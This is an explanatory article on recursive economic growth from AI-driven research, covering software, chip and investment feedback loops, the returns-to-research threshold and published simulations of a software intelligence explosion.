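# Recursive Economic Growth from AI-Driven Research

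## How a gain in AI efficiency can lead to further gains

Recursive economic growth from AI-driven research is growth that leads to further growth because AI systems do part of the work of improving AI, or earn the money that pays for more AI. The idea draws on the economics of innovation and on older speculation about machines that design machines. It has become a practical question because AI companies now leave most of their programming to their own AI systems, as Chan, Winter and colleagues report in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026). Economists and forecasters disagree about whether such growth would keep speeding up, settle at a steady pace or fade.

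Suppose AI does all the research at a laboratory whose chips can run 1,000 AI researchers, each as productive as a human one. After a year, they find a way to run the same system with half the computation, so the lab can now run 2,000 researchers on the same chips. Whether progress then speeds up depends on how much the extra thousand add. If 2,000 researchers find the next halving in nine months, and 4,000 find the one after that in seven, progress is speeding up without any outside input. If the next halving is so much harder that 2,000 researchers need sixteen months to find it, the intervals lengthen and the feedback weakens, although efficiency still rises. The economist Phil Trammell, in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026), gives a feedback loop of this kind as the simplest model of "recursive self-improvement", the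 usual name for AI improving AI.

AI labour, the amount of work that AI systems can do, is the product of compute (K) and software efficiency (S). Compute is the stock of computing hardware, measured by the operations it can perform. Software efficiency is how much AI work a given amount of compute yields. The lab in the example doubled its AI labour by doubling S while K stayed the same. Doubling its number of chips would have had the same effect but cost far more.

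Chan and colleagues estimate how large a workforce of automated researchers could run on existing hardware. OpenAI has the capacity to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day (a token is a word or a piece of one). On a set of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, which Chan and colleagues count as one researcher's working day. Dividing the daily total by that figure gives 20 million researchers, or between 2 million and 200 million if the estimate is off by up to a factor of ten. The estimate generously assumes that expert-quality AI would cost no more to run than today's systems, and it leaves no capacity for paying customers. But even a hundredth of the central figure would be 200,000 researchers, while frontier AI companies employ thousands.

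### The three routes

A gain in AI labour can return as a further gain through software, through chips or through money.

The example follows the software route, in which AI labour does research, the research raises S, and a higher S means more AI labour from the same chips. This route can take many forms. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) mentions AI that makes its successor cheaper to train, AI that adjusts its own weights (the numbers inside a model that training sets), and AI that rewrites its harness, the surrounding program that gives a model tools and instructions. The software route is fast because a lab can run an improved system almost immediately on every chip it already owns.

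AI can also improve the design of chips or the machinery and processes used to make them. This raises hardware quality (H), the amount of compute that a given investment buys. The gain arrives more slowly because a better design doesn't improve the chips already in the data centre, and Chan and colleagues note that hardware improvements typically require manufacturing and construction cycles that last years.

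One feedback loop runs through money and requires no new discoveries. More AI labour produces more goods and services that people will pay for, the earnings buy more chips, and the chips run more AI labour. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) note that the earnings can be either the output of a whole economy or the revenue of a single AI company. A single company can buy more chips as it grows without much effect on their price, and according to the paper, the loop is plainly under way already at this scale.

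These routes reinforce one another. Better software raises what each new chip can earn, and better chips let each dollar of earnings buy more computing power. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models two feedback loops together. In the technological loop, research in one sector raises the productivity of research in others. In the economic loop, higher output finances more research. The outcome in the model depends on the combined strength of the two loops, so a software loop too weak to accelerate alone might still do so with help from investment.

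Human population growth once created a similar feedback loop, in which more ideas supported more people, who then had more ideas. Many economists use this loop to explain the long rise in growth rates before the twentieth century. It stopped working when rising incomes no longer led people to have more children. A company that profits from a discovery can hire researchers away from its rivals, but its profits do not increase the number of researchers in the next generation. AI changes this because companies can buy more AI workers. *The Transformative Effects of AI on International Economics* (2023), a literature review, credits Tom Davidson with describing the new loop in 2021, in which ideas lead to more AI systems, which lead to more ideas. In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2023), Trammell and Korinek consider the extreme case in which machines do all the work of production,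 including making more machines, so that an economy can expand its labour supply by having machines replicate themselves.

### How much the extra researchers add

Economists describe the strength of each link in these loops with an elasticity, which is the percentage change in one quantity caused by a 1% change in another, with everything else fixed. If 1% more researchers make progress 0.5% faster, the elasticity of progress to researchers is 0.5. Elasticities are convenient because they multiply along a chain. If 1% more efficiency gives 1% more AI labour, and 1% more AI labour gives 0.5% faster research, then 1% more efficiency gives 0.5% faster research.

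Two forces keep the extra thousand researchers in the example from being worth as much as the first thousand.

One factor is the parallel penalty, which means that doubling the number of researchers may not double the speed of research. A factory with twice the workers, machines and land can at least double its output, but a second copy of the same discovery is worth nothing, as Trammell explains. Additional researchers help only if they can divide the work into different useful parts and combine the results. Some steps also have to wait for others, so a robot factory will not double its productivity in ten minutes however many engineers join it. Copies of one AI system may be easier to coordinate than people, since they can start with the same knowledge and share their records. But they also tend to think alike, and Trammell remarks that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics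 more slowly than an Einstein and a Bohr. Lambda, an elasticity, represents the penalty. At a lambda of 1, doubling the researchers doubles the speed of research. At 0.5, it makes research only about 1.4 times as fast.

The other force is diminishing returns, represented by beta. Researchers find the easy improvements first, and each advance makes the next one harder. At a beta of 1, every doubling of efficiency makes the next doubling twice as hard. The parallel penalty comes from many people working at once and would disappear if they worked one after another, but diminishing returns would affect even a lone researcher just as much, because they depend on how much researchers have already found.

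Suppose that lambda and beta are both 1 in the lab example. The 2,000 researchers face a problem twice as hard with twice the staff, so the next doubling of efficiency takes as long as the last. If lambda is 0.5 instead, the next doubling takes about 1.4 times as long, and the one after that takes about 1.4 times as long again. The loop accelerates only if lambda is larger than beta.

In balanced growth, which economists usually expect of a modern economy, the main quantities each grow at a constant percentage rate. With lambda and beta at 1 and only human researchers, a field's technology improves by 2% a year if its research staff grows by 2% a year. If the staff stops growing, the field still makes discoveries, but the percentage gain shrinks each year. This kind of balanced growth therefore depends on a steady supply of new researchers from outside the field. In the AI loop, improvements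 in AI would provide the added research labor.

Exponential growth is growth at a constant percentage rate, although in ordinary speech "exponential" often just means fast. It is the middle of three growth patterns. The table shows three imaginary labs that each start with 1,000 AI researchers.

| Pattern | What each year adds | Start | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
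| Linear | The same number every year | 1,000 | 2,000 | 3,000 | 4,000 | 5,000 |
| Exponential | A number in proportion to the total | 1,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 | 8,000 | 16,000 |
| Faster than exponential | A rising multiple of the total | 1,000 | 2,000 | 6,000 | 24,000 | 120,000 |

Growth that is faster than exponential comes in more than one kind. In some equations, the quantity reaches infinity at a definite date, which mathematicians call a finite-time singularity. Such an equation must stop applying before that date. Ord shows that faster-than-exponential growth does not always lead to a singularity. If a quantity grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next, 30% in the one after, and so on, it eventually exceeds any exponential but remains finite at every date.

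AI could speed up growth without changing the shape of the growth curve. For example, if AI made research ten times as fast and then had no further effect, each year would bring a decade's worth of progress at the old rate. Ord observes that even this one-off gain would bring many of the dangers that people associate with runaway growth.

### Efficiency, capability and output

So far the lab's AI researchers have become cheaper to run but no more capable. Chan and colleagues distinguish efficiency improvements, which let a new system do the same tasks about as well as an old one with less compute or data, from capability improvements, which let it do those tasks better or do new ones. GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, illustrates the first kind. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that by 2026 better algorithms had cut the training needed to match it by a factor of 700.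 A model matching GPT-2 would then have cost almost nothing to train, but it would have been no more capable than the original.

In practice, labs spend much of what they save through efficiency on training more capable models. Nobody knows how much capability a given gain in efficiency produces. In their model of the loop, Chan and colleagues assume that gains in capability raise the effective number of researchers in direct proportion, an assumption they call potentially questionable. Capability also lacks a natural unit. Ord gives the example of chess programs, which have improved roughly linearly on the Elo scale, the standard rating of players. But Elo is logarithmic, so the same programs have improved exponentially when measured by their odds of beating a fixed opponent.

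Most of the formal work therefore models efficiency, which is easier to count than intelligence. Ord points out that a model in which AI labour equals compute times efficiency, and in which research raises efficiency, describes an "efficiency explosion", or more exactly a "labour explosion", in which the number of workers grows but their intelligence stays the same. Ord regards this as a rough lower bound on what could happen, since the AI workers could also make their successors more intelligent, and presumably would if that were more productive. That seems right, and Chan and colleagues add a reason to expect more, which is that mediocre researchers may not be able to replace one genius, however many of them there are. But if a million copies of one system contribute much less than a million different minds would, the labour explosion is smaller than the multiplication suggests, and the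 lower bound is less reliable.

Output, the goods and services that an economy produces, is linked even less directly to AI efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which make AI useful across the economy. Only the narrow kind has to improve for the software loop to run. An AI system might become superb at optimising code, where a computer can check the answer in seconds, but improve little at work where good data are scarce and results are hard to judge. Efficiency would then accelerate inside the lab while economic growth barely changed. Output can also rise without any improvement in software, because companies buy more chips. The word "explosive" obscures these differences. For the economy, it commonly means output growth of 30% a year or more, whereas Davidson and colleagues use it for any growth whose rate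 keeps rising.

### Where the idea comes from

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at all such activities "could design even better machines". Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. Twenty years later, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff quantified a version of the argument, which Ord retells. If computers did the research that doubles computing speed, each doubling would take half as long as the one before. The first would take two years, the next one year and the next six months, and speed would become infinite after four years. Neither Good's conclusion nor Solomonoff's calculation allows for the research becoming harder.

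Growth models of the early 1990s implied that an economy with more researchers should grow faster. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, found that the record of industrialised countries contradicted this, and proposed a model in which ideas get harder to find and long-run growth depends on population growth. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, a 2017 working paper by Aghion, Jones and Jones, treated AI as the latest stage in two centuries of automation and asked what happens when machines take over the production of ideas as well as goods. It found that essential tasks that are hard to improve could limit growth even as other tasks improve. Several recent models use Jones's equation but replace the population of human researchers with compute multiplied by software efficiency. Because research raises software efficiency, it increases its own input, and growth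 can again speed up without more people.

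## When the loop accelerates and when it dies away

Jones's equation, with AI labour in place of human researchers, gives a simple test of whether AI research can keep speeding up without outside help. For AI software, the original equation is

dS/dt = δ × R^λ × S^(1−β)

The left side is how much software efficiency (S) rises per unit of time. R is research effort, and δ is a constant that sets the units. The exponents λ (lambda) and β (beta) are the parallel penalty and diminishing returns. Dividing both sides by S gives the percentage growth rate:

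growth rate of S = δ × R^λ × S^(−β)

With effort fixed, each doubling of S divides the growth rate by 2^β.

Now let AI do all the research, so that AI labour, K × S, takes the place of R:

growth rate of S = δ × K^λ × S^(λ−β)

Compute (K) stays fixed here to isolate the effect of software. Whether growth speeds up then depends on the exponent λ − β. If λ is larger than β, the growth rate rises as S rises. If the two are equal, S drops out and software improves at a constant percentage rate. If λ is smaller, the growth rate falls as S rises. The condition for growth to speed up is usually written as r > 1, where r = λ/β.

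This r measures the returns to research. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) explains it with a doubling of researchers. If software efficiency also doubles, r is 1, and if efficiency quadruples, r is 2. Because extra researchers take time to produce results, *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) defines r as the number of times software doubles when cumulative research doubles. Cumulative research is all the work done in the field so far. With this definition, r can be estimated from the record of human research. If a field's research input grows by 10% a year over a long period and its efficiency grows by 15%, its r is 1.5. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026), published central estimates for software run from about 0.8 to 4, so the evidence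 falls on both sides of the threshold.

The derivation assumes that a 1% gain in S yields 1% more research labour. This is true by definition if S measures how efficiently a given system runs, but not if a lab uses the gain for more capable systems. If a 1% gain in S added only 0.8% to research labour, λ would have to be more than 25% larger than β for growth to speed up. The equation itself is also open to question because, as Chan and colleagues point out, economists have validated such models against growth of a few percent a year, far slower than the growth at issue here.

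### Three labs, five doublings

Each doubling of S multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ−β), so the next doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long. The table shows three hypothetical labs in which all the researchers are AIs and the stock of chips is fixed. Each lab takes 12 months to double its efficiency for the first time.

| | λ = 0.5, β = 1 | λ = 1, β = 1 | λ = 1, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns to research (r) | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
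| Length of each doubling relative to the last | 1.41 | 1 | 0.71 |
| First doubling | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 17 | 12 | 8.5 |
| Third | 24 | 12 | 6 |
| Fourth | 34 | 12 | 4.2 |
| Fifth | 48 | 12 | 3 |
| Total for five doublings | about 135 months | 60 months | about 34 months |

All three labs end up with software 32 times as efficient as at the start. If they continue, the gap between them widens. Ten doublings, roughly a thousandfold gain, take about 75 years in the first lab, 10 years in the second and 40 months in the third.

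In the third lab, the doubling times shrink fast enough that their sum never exceeds 12 / (1 − 0.71), or about 41 months, no matter how many doublings are added. This is the finite-time singularity described in the previous section, and no real lab would reach it. The equation can still be useful before that point. Ord observes that such a curve might fit for only a short time yet cover a very large range of capabilities, because so much of the growth happens in that time.

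r shows which side of the threshold a lab is on, but not how fast the lab progresses. A lab with a λ of 0.5 and a β of 0.25 also has an r of 2, but each of its doublings takes 0.84 times as long as the last, and its limit comes after about 75 months instead of 41. For this reason, Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, estimate the parallel penalty separately from r.

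The definition of r also varies between papers. Ord uses it for the whole exponent on efficiency in the equation for dS/dt, which is 1 + λ − β, rather than for λ / β. For the third lab, Ord's r is 1.5, while λ / β is 2. The two definitions agree at the threshold and whenever β is 1, so the difference is easy to miss. Davidson and Houlden multiply λ / β by labour's share of the research input, because research in their model needs computing power for experiments as well as labour. Discounting their r again for scarce experimental compute would count the same obstacle twice.

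### Why "AI improves AI" is not enough

In all three labs in the table, AI does all the research and each improved version does more research than the one before, but only the third lab accelerates. Good concluded that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow from these conditions. Cunningham and colleagues cite his sentence as an example of treating full automation as sufficient, and object that diminishing returns or a bottleneck could prevent the explosion.

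Eth and Davidson illustrate the same point with a toy model in which progress consists of writing papers. Each AI researcher writes one paper a month, and a lab starts with a single researcher. Two papers are enough to double efficiency, so after two months the same hardware runs two researchers. If the next doubling takes 6 papers and the one after that takes 18, two researchers need three months for the 6 papers, and four researchers need four and a half months for the 18. Each doubling takes longer than the last because the number of papers required grows faster than the workforce. If each doubling instead takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the last, the second takes a month and a half, the third takes just over a month, and infinitely many doublings take eight months in total. The tipping point between slowing down and speeding up is a factor of exactly two.

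Feedback without acceleration is common. Interest on a savings account earns interest, but the balance's growth rate stays the same. Better computer chips have long powered better tools for designing chips, as Chan and colleagues note, but the industry has still needed many more researchers to sustain its rate of progress.

The older loop between human population and ideas, by contrast, accelerated for a long time. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, report that the human population was about 200 million in the year 0 and that its next five doublings took 1,100, 660, 140, 60 and 40 years.

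Good could reply that the three labs only get more researchers, whereas a real lab would also get cleverer ones, which would strengthen the loop. Davidson and Houlden double their estimate of r for this reason, then adjust it downward for several others. Good may therefore be right about the outcome, but that depends on the sizes of λ and β and on how much extra intelligence helps research, none of which can be worked out from the definition of an ultraintelligent machine.

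### A faster pace and a rising pace

Automating a lab would probably cause a jump in the speed of research whatever the value of r. Davidson and Houlden consider AI that replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable copies, each thinking 30 times as fast. This multiplies research labour by 900, but in a simple version of their model, software progress becomes only about 15 times as fast. The fixed supply of computing power for experiments limits the gains from both faster thinking and extra researchers. Faster thinking speeds up progress by a factor of 5.5, while the extra researchers contribute a factor of only 2.8 because they work in parallel and so also incur the parallel penalty. After weighing surveys of AI researchers and other evidence, Davidson and Houlden estimate a speed-up of between 2 and 32 times, with a median of 8.

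That jump happens once, whereas self-sustaining acceleration means that the pace keeps rising with no further increase in people, chips or other outside inputs. A lab can have the jump without the acceleration, or the acceleration without the jump.

Eth and Davidson give an example of a large jump followed by a slowdown. The first doubling of software efficiency after full automation takes a month, but r is 0.7, so each doubling takes 35% longer than the last. The next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Software still improves about thirtyfold in under a year, which Eth and Davidson compare, very roughly, with the current yearly improvement of leading AI systems from software, better chips and higher spending combined.

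The opposite case is a lab with no initial jump and an r just above 1. Suppose λ is 1, β is 0.95, and the first doubling takes 12 months. This lab's growth is self-sustaining, but it would take 60 doublings and almost 26 years to become eight times as fast. Sixty doublings would improve the software by a factor of about 10^18, more than the 6 to 16 factors of ten that Davidson and Houlden guess would remain before software reached its limits. A loop with r below 1 could therefore change the next decade much more than a loop with r above 1. Whether r is above or below 1 matters most when it is far from 1.

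Acceleration can also be real but temporary. Cunningham and colleagues describe "growth spurts", in which AI speeds up one part of the work until another part, which it can't improve, limits progress. Suppose that running a model involves two processes that each use half the computing power, and AI researchers know how to improve only one. Progress might accelerate for a while. But even if that process used no computing power at all, the other would use as much as before, so overall efficiency could at most double. A low limit on possible improvement has the same effect. Code that already gets 50% of the theoretical maximum performance out of a chip can only become twice as fast.

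Definitions of self-sustaining acceleration differ on whether a spurt counts. Cunningham and colleagues call acceleration self-sustaining at a point in time if, with outside inputs fixed, a higher level of technology brings a higher growth rate. Tadepalli requires the growth rate to keep rising in proportion as technology improves without limit, which excludes spurts. This stricter definition is convenient in a model, but no real technology could satisfy it, since r must fall below 1 as software nears physical limits. In practice, the important question is how many doublings a spurt lasts.

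### When people still do part of the research

Suppose AI can do only a fraction f of research tasks, rather than all of them as assumed so far, and that every task matters equally. In the simplest model, 1% more AI labour raises total research effort by f%. If AI does 60% of the tasks, for example, effort rises by 0.6%. The exponent on S in the growth rate becomes f × λ − β, so growth speeds up only if f × λ exceeds β, or equivalently if f × r exceeds 1.

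This product, f × r, is the loop gain. A 1% increase in software efficiency gives 1% more AI labour, which gives f% more research effort, which eventually gives f × r% more efficiency. In this model, the loop accelerates when the loop gain is above 1. If r is 1.5, that happens once AI can do more than two-thirds of the tasks. If r is 1.1, AI has to do more than about 91% of them. If r is 0.9, the loop doesn't accelerate even with full automation.

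The rule predicts acceleration too readily if some tasks are essential. It assumes an elasticity of substitution between tasks (theta) of 1, which means that more work on the automated tasks can always compensate for too little work on the others, with no loss of effect as the imbalance grows. Tadepalli studies the case where theta is below 1, so that too little work on some tasks limits the benefit of work on the others. Research effort then has a ceiling for any fixed f. With theta at 0.5 and 90% of tasks automated, no amount of AI labour can raise effort above 100 times what the human researchers could achieve alone. The simple rule has no such ceiling. With the same share of tasks automated and r at 1.5, it gives a loop gain of 1.35 and predicts that acceleration continues indefinitely.

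Acceleration can continue past that ceiling only if AI keeps taking over the remaining tasks. Tadepalli therefore finds that two conditions must both hold. Efficiency has to rise fast enough to overcome diminishing returns, much as it does under full automation, and the share of tasks that only people can do has to shrink fast enough. If only efficiency improves, AI labour builds up on the automated tasks while the tasks left to people hold back progress. If AI only learns new tasks, the lab must spread the same amount of AI labour over more of them, and total research effort can never exceed the human and AI labour combined.

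A very fast rise in efficiency cannot make up for slow automation, nor can very fast automation make up for a slow rise in efficiency. The product f × r is still a useful measure of the loop's gain at a given moment, provided that f measures how strongly research effort currently responds to AI labour. But when some tasks are essential, that response weakens as AI labour becomes plentiful, so a loop gain above 1 today does not guarantee one later.

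### Adding loops together

Cunningham and colleagues offer a general rule for systems with several feedback loops. They draw the system as a diagram of arrows and label each arrow with an elasticity. They multiply the elasticities along each loop to get its strength, then add the strengths of the loops to get the strength of the whole system. When software efficiency is the only thing that accumulates, growth speeds up if this total exceeds 1, because a 1% increase in efficiency then raises the rate of improvement by more than 1%.

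The software route contains two loops. In the first, existing software affects the next discovery directly, with an elasticity of 1 − β. In the second, software raises AI labour with an elasticity of 1, AI labour raises research effort with an elasticity of f, and effort raises the rate of discovery with an elasticity of λ, which gives a product of f × λ. Progress accelerates if the two loops sum to more than 1, which is equivalent to f × r exceeding 1. If β is 0.6, λ is 0.5 and f is 0.9, the direct loop contributes 0.4 and the loop through AI labour contributes 0.45. The total is 0.85 and f × r is 0.75, both below 1, so progress slows down.

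Chips need slightly different arithmetic because they accumulate too. Here we add the loop gains, which already allow for diminishing returns in each loop. If 1% more AI labour earns the company 0.3% more revenue, and its stock of chips eventually grows in proportion, the loop through money has a gain of 0.3. Either loop alone would fade, but their combined gain of 1.05 is just enough for growth to accelerate. Davidson and colleagues extend this kind of calculation to an economy with many research sectors that help one another.

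Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill likewise add the r values for software, chip design and chip production, which is why they think acceleration is more likely when all three loops operate than when only the software loop does. The sum does not show how soon the acceleration would come. The strengths of the loops are also correlated. If extra intelligence helps research very little, the software and chip design loops are both weak, so neither can make up for the weakness of the other. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill conclude that this correlation makes both very fast acceleration and no acceleration more plausible than if the loops were independent.

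## The view that better software alone is enough

Some researchers think the software loop could accelerate by itself, on chips that a lab already owns. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argued this in March 2025, calling it a "software intelligence explosion". Davidson works at Forethought, an Oxford institute that studies the impact of AI, and has since developed the argument with other co-authors.

### The argument in three steps

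The argument starts from how fast software already improves. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the computation needed to train a model to a given standard halves every eight or nine months. This estimate excludes gains from work done after a model's main training, such as fine-tuning, better prompts and better tools. Davidson and Houlden include those gains and estimate a halving time of about six months.

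Chan and colleagues estimate that full automation would then expand a lab's workforce from thousands of researchers to the equivalent of millions. They argue that this should matter because AI progress would probably slow dramatically if today's researchers were ten times fewer or ten times slower. This thought experiment is weaker than it looks, because adding researchers might not speed up progress as much as losing them would slow it down. Hiring ninety more cooks for a restaurant kitchen that has ten won't multiply its meals by ten, even though losing nine of the ten would mean far fewer meals.

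Finally, the returns to research (r) may exceed 1. In the computer-vision data that Davidson and Houlden consider the best available, training efficiency doubled 1.4 times for each doubling of the number of researchers. If r is below 1, the larger workforce would speed up research at first, but progress would not keep accelerating.

None of this requires more chips. Davidson and Houlden expect the supply of chips to keep growing, and hold it fixed only to see how much progress better software alone could bring.

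### Why software would move first

Software improvements need no new factories, and they reach every copy of a system at once. When a human researcher works out a better way to run experiments, colleagues have to learn it one by one, and each new recruit starts from the beginning. *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes AI workers that copy themselves instantly and share whatever one copy learns with all the others. Davidson and Houlden add that copies might exchange their internal states directly instead of putting everything into words. They guess that better coordination would be worth a factor of 3 to 10.

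AI research may also be easier to automate than most work. Chan and colleagues point out that it is mostly digital and has many clear measures of success. Automating it would give a company a large advantage over its rivals, and AI companies have better data on their own work than on anyone else's.

A recent change in how models use computing power may help too. In the Forethought essay *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (2026), James Tillman argues that early reasoning models stopped improving once they had used as much computation on a problem as they typically used on each problem in training. Some newer models keep improving well beyond that point, though perhaps only in certain fields. A lab could then devote an enormous amount of computation to one valuable question, such as how to find a more efficient learning algorithm, without first training on many problems of that size. The computation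 would still come out of the lab's fixed stock, leaving less for other research.

According to 80,000 Hours, people who hold this view expect steady progress to give way to 3 to 12 months of very rapid software improvement, after which the resulting AI workers turn to making chips and robots. The case for software moving first rests mainly on speed. In the same article, 80,000 Hours considers the evidence for the feedback loop through chips stronger than the evidence for the one through software.

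### A simulation of the software loop

Davidson and Houlden built a simple model to estimate how far and how fast the loop would go. The simulation begins when a lab deploys AI that can do all of its research. At each step, the model doubles software efficiency and calculates how long the next doubling will take. It assumes that the stock of chips never grows and that nobody pauses the work for a safety or legal review. The value of r falls a little with every doubling and reaches zero at a ceiling, where software can't improve any further.

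Davidson and Houlden's model has four uncertain inputs and two fixed ones. They gave each uncertain input a range, drew values from the ranges at random many times, and counted how often progress reached various speeds.

| Input | Value | Data behind it | Judgement behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 to 32 times, median 8 | None directly | Researchers' opinions and a simple economic model |
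| Returns to research (r) | 0.4 to 3.6, median 1.2 | Record of computer vision | Five adjustments to that record |
| Doublings of research speed from one doubling of AI labour | 0.15 to 0.6, median 0.3 | None that Davidson and Houlden consider good | A guess at the parallel penalty and at the importance of labour |
| Distance to the software ceiling | 6 to 16 factors of ten | Rough estimates of the computation in human learning | Nearly everything else |
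| Recent doubling time of software | 3 months | Epoch AI's eight or nine months | Allowances for later-stage improvements and greater capability |
| Share of recent AI progress due to software | Half | Trends in computing power and efficiency | Rounding to an even split |

Davidson and Houlden drew on a survey of just five AI researchers to estimate the initial speed-up. Asked directly, the researchers estimated that AI progress as a whole would be 2 to 20 times faster, which corresponds to a typical speed-up of about 10 times for software. Their estimates of the separate sources of the gain, such as fewer bugs and smaller experiments, implied 28 times. A different set of interviews, about how much researchers would slow down with less computing power, implied 21 times. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median of 8 times, partly because weaker AI systems would already have made the easiest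 improvements.

The estimate of r is partly based on measurement, but its median of 1.2 depends heavily on adjustments. Allowing for more capable models and for improvements after training raises the measured value from 1.4 to about 4. Allowing for the fixed stock of chips, and for research getting harder as software nears its limits, lowers it to 1.2. The last adjustment alone subtracts 0.5, so modest changes in any of these judgements could put the median below 1.

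The ceiling is the most speculative input. Davidson and Houlden assume that the first AI able to take over a lab's research needs about 10^28 operations to train. They estimate that a person's first thirty years of learning take about 10^24, so AI training could become 10,000 times (4 factors of ten) as efficient before it matched human learning. They widen this to between 2 and 6 factors of ten. To estimate how much further software could go, they list ways in which human learning falls short of the ideal. For example, a brain sees very little data for its size, and a machine-learning expert spends much of life learning things unrelated to machine learning. Multiplying their guesses gives a further 4 to 14 factors of ten, which they cut to between 4 and 10 in case some gains overlap.

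Even the low end of the total would far exceed the historical record, in which the computation needed to match GPT-2 fell 700-fold, or less than three factors of ten. In an online comment on Davidson and Houlden's paper, one of the two explained that the method was to ask various people for guesses and have others review them, and accepted that the range should be much wider, with more probability on very dramatic outcomes. A wider range could also include ceilings so low that the loop would soon stop.

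### How many years of progress fit into one

The simulation measures its results in years of AI progress at the recent rate, counting both better software and more computing power. Software accounts for half of that rate, so fitting three years of progress into one through software alone takes six years' worth of software improvement.

| Progress at the recent rate | Within one year | Within four months |
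|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | About 60% | About 40% |
| At least 10 years | About 20% | About 10% |

The first version of ChatGPT came three years after GPT-2, and o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025, came another three years later. Davidson and Houlden think the same amount of progress, starting from AI that already matches human experts at AI research, would produce systems well beyond human ability in many fields. They have little confidence in the exact percentages. They conclude more broadly that progress averaged over a year could easily be more than 3 times as fast as now and might be more than 10 times as fast, but would not be 30 times as fast without a fundamentally new approach to AI.

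When the model is run once with every input at its median, the first doubling of software takes about 11 days instead of three months. Doublings then get slightly shorter until the ninth, which takes just under 10 days. By then r has fallen below 1, and each later doubling takes longer than the last. Software doubles about 26 times over the year, which amounts to a little over three years of overall progress. If it had kept its initial pace, eight times the recent one, it would have doubled 32 times.

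In this run, the initial jump therefore accounts for nearly all the progress, and the period of acceleration does not make up for the later slowdown. The 60% figure is evidence for a large burst of progress more than for sustained acceleration. Someone who thinks r is slightly below 1 could still accept it fairly easily, but not someone who doubts that AI labour would speed up research eightfold. The ten-year outcomes, by contrast, typically require acceleration to last a long time, with a ceiling more than 10 orders of magnitude away and an r that stays high until software is close to that ceiling.

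Davidson and Houlden also tested a version in which AI gradually takes over research during the five years before full automation. The chance of three years of progress in one hardly changed, but the chance of ten years in one rose to about 30%. They attribute the rise to the more generous values they used for r and the ceiling with an earlier starting date, so it is not evidence that gradual automation makes progress faster. Allowing for the time needed to train new models changed both figures by a percentage point or two.

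### The argument in 2026

Eth and Davidson co-wrote Chan and colleagues' September 2026 paper, whose 22 authors also include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. Its conclusions are more cautious than the simulation's. Chan and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and give no probability that progress would accelerate, but they consider the possibility serious enough for governments to prepare now.

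Its main calculation also differs in having no initial jump. Software starts out improving at its recent pace, which Chan and colleagues take to be one doubling every four and a half months, and AI does all the research. Using averages from the three fields that Ho and Whitfill studied, they set lambda at 1.40 and beta at 1.01, so each doubling takes 76% as long as the last. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, software is improving more than ten times as fast as at the start, and progress that would take a year at today's pace takes about five weeks.

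The lambda in this calculation, 1.40, is surprisingly high. It means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress more than two and a half times as fast. With Davidson and Houlden's lambda of 0.6 and the same r, the tenfold acceleration would take about three years instead of a year and a half. Both the 2025 simulation and the 2026 calculation show dramatic progress within a year or two, but it comes mostly from a jump in the first and entirely from acceleration in the second, so their agreement is less reassuring than it would be if they supported the same mechanism.

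Chan and colleagues acknowledge four kinds of friction: diminishing returns, shortages of computing power and data, tasks that are hard to automate, and processes that take a fixed amount of time, such as long training runs. They find the evidence on diminishing returns favourable but limited, and the evidence on computing power mixed. They have only indirect evidence that fast enough automation of other tasks could make up for the tasks that are hard to automate.

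Data could limit the loop even if computing power did not. The supply of text on the internet is growing too slowly to support the current rate of AI progress beyond 2028, and people may struggle to write useful examples for systems that outperform them. In mathematics and coding, models now learn from their own attempts, because a computer can check the results. Chan and colleagues think AI research could work similarly, since an AI system can make a change and test whether it speeds up its own progress. Feedback in biology is slower and more expensive. If learning from checked attempts works only in some fields, the software loop could continue while AI improved much less in other fields.

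### Whether full automation can be assumed

Davidson and Houlden's probabilities apply only if AI can already do all of a lab's research. Someone who sees a 50% chance of that by 2030 should put the chance that a burst of three years' progress in one year begins by then at about 30%, not 60%. A reader commenting on *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* objected that researchers should instead study which real tasks AI would have to take over and what stands in the way. The reader mentioned learning from few examples, coping with unfamiliar situations and continuing to learn on the job. The objection is fair, because we can't infer from any value of r that AI will overcome those obstacles.

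Evidence on the length of tasks AI can complete gives a partial answer. In 2022, the leading model could complete about half of a set of tasks that take a person 30 seconds. By spring 2026, the leading model had the same success rate on tasks that take a person about 12 hours, according to Clark (2026) in *Automating AI Research*. Chan and colleagues calculate that if the trend since 2024 continued, AI would complete projects that take a person several months by mid-2028. But succeeding half the time on a selection of tasks is much less than doing every task in a laboratory. The same paper notes that GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's research debugging problems, which experienced people can solve in hours or days.

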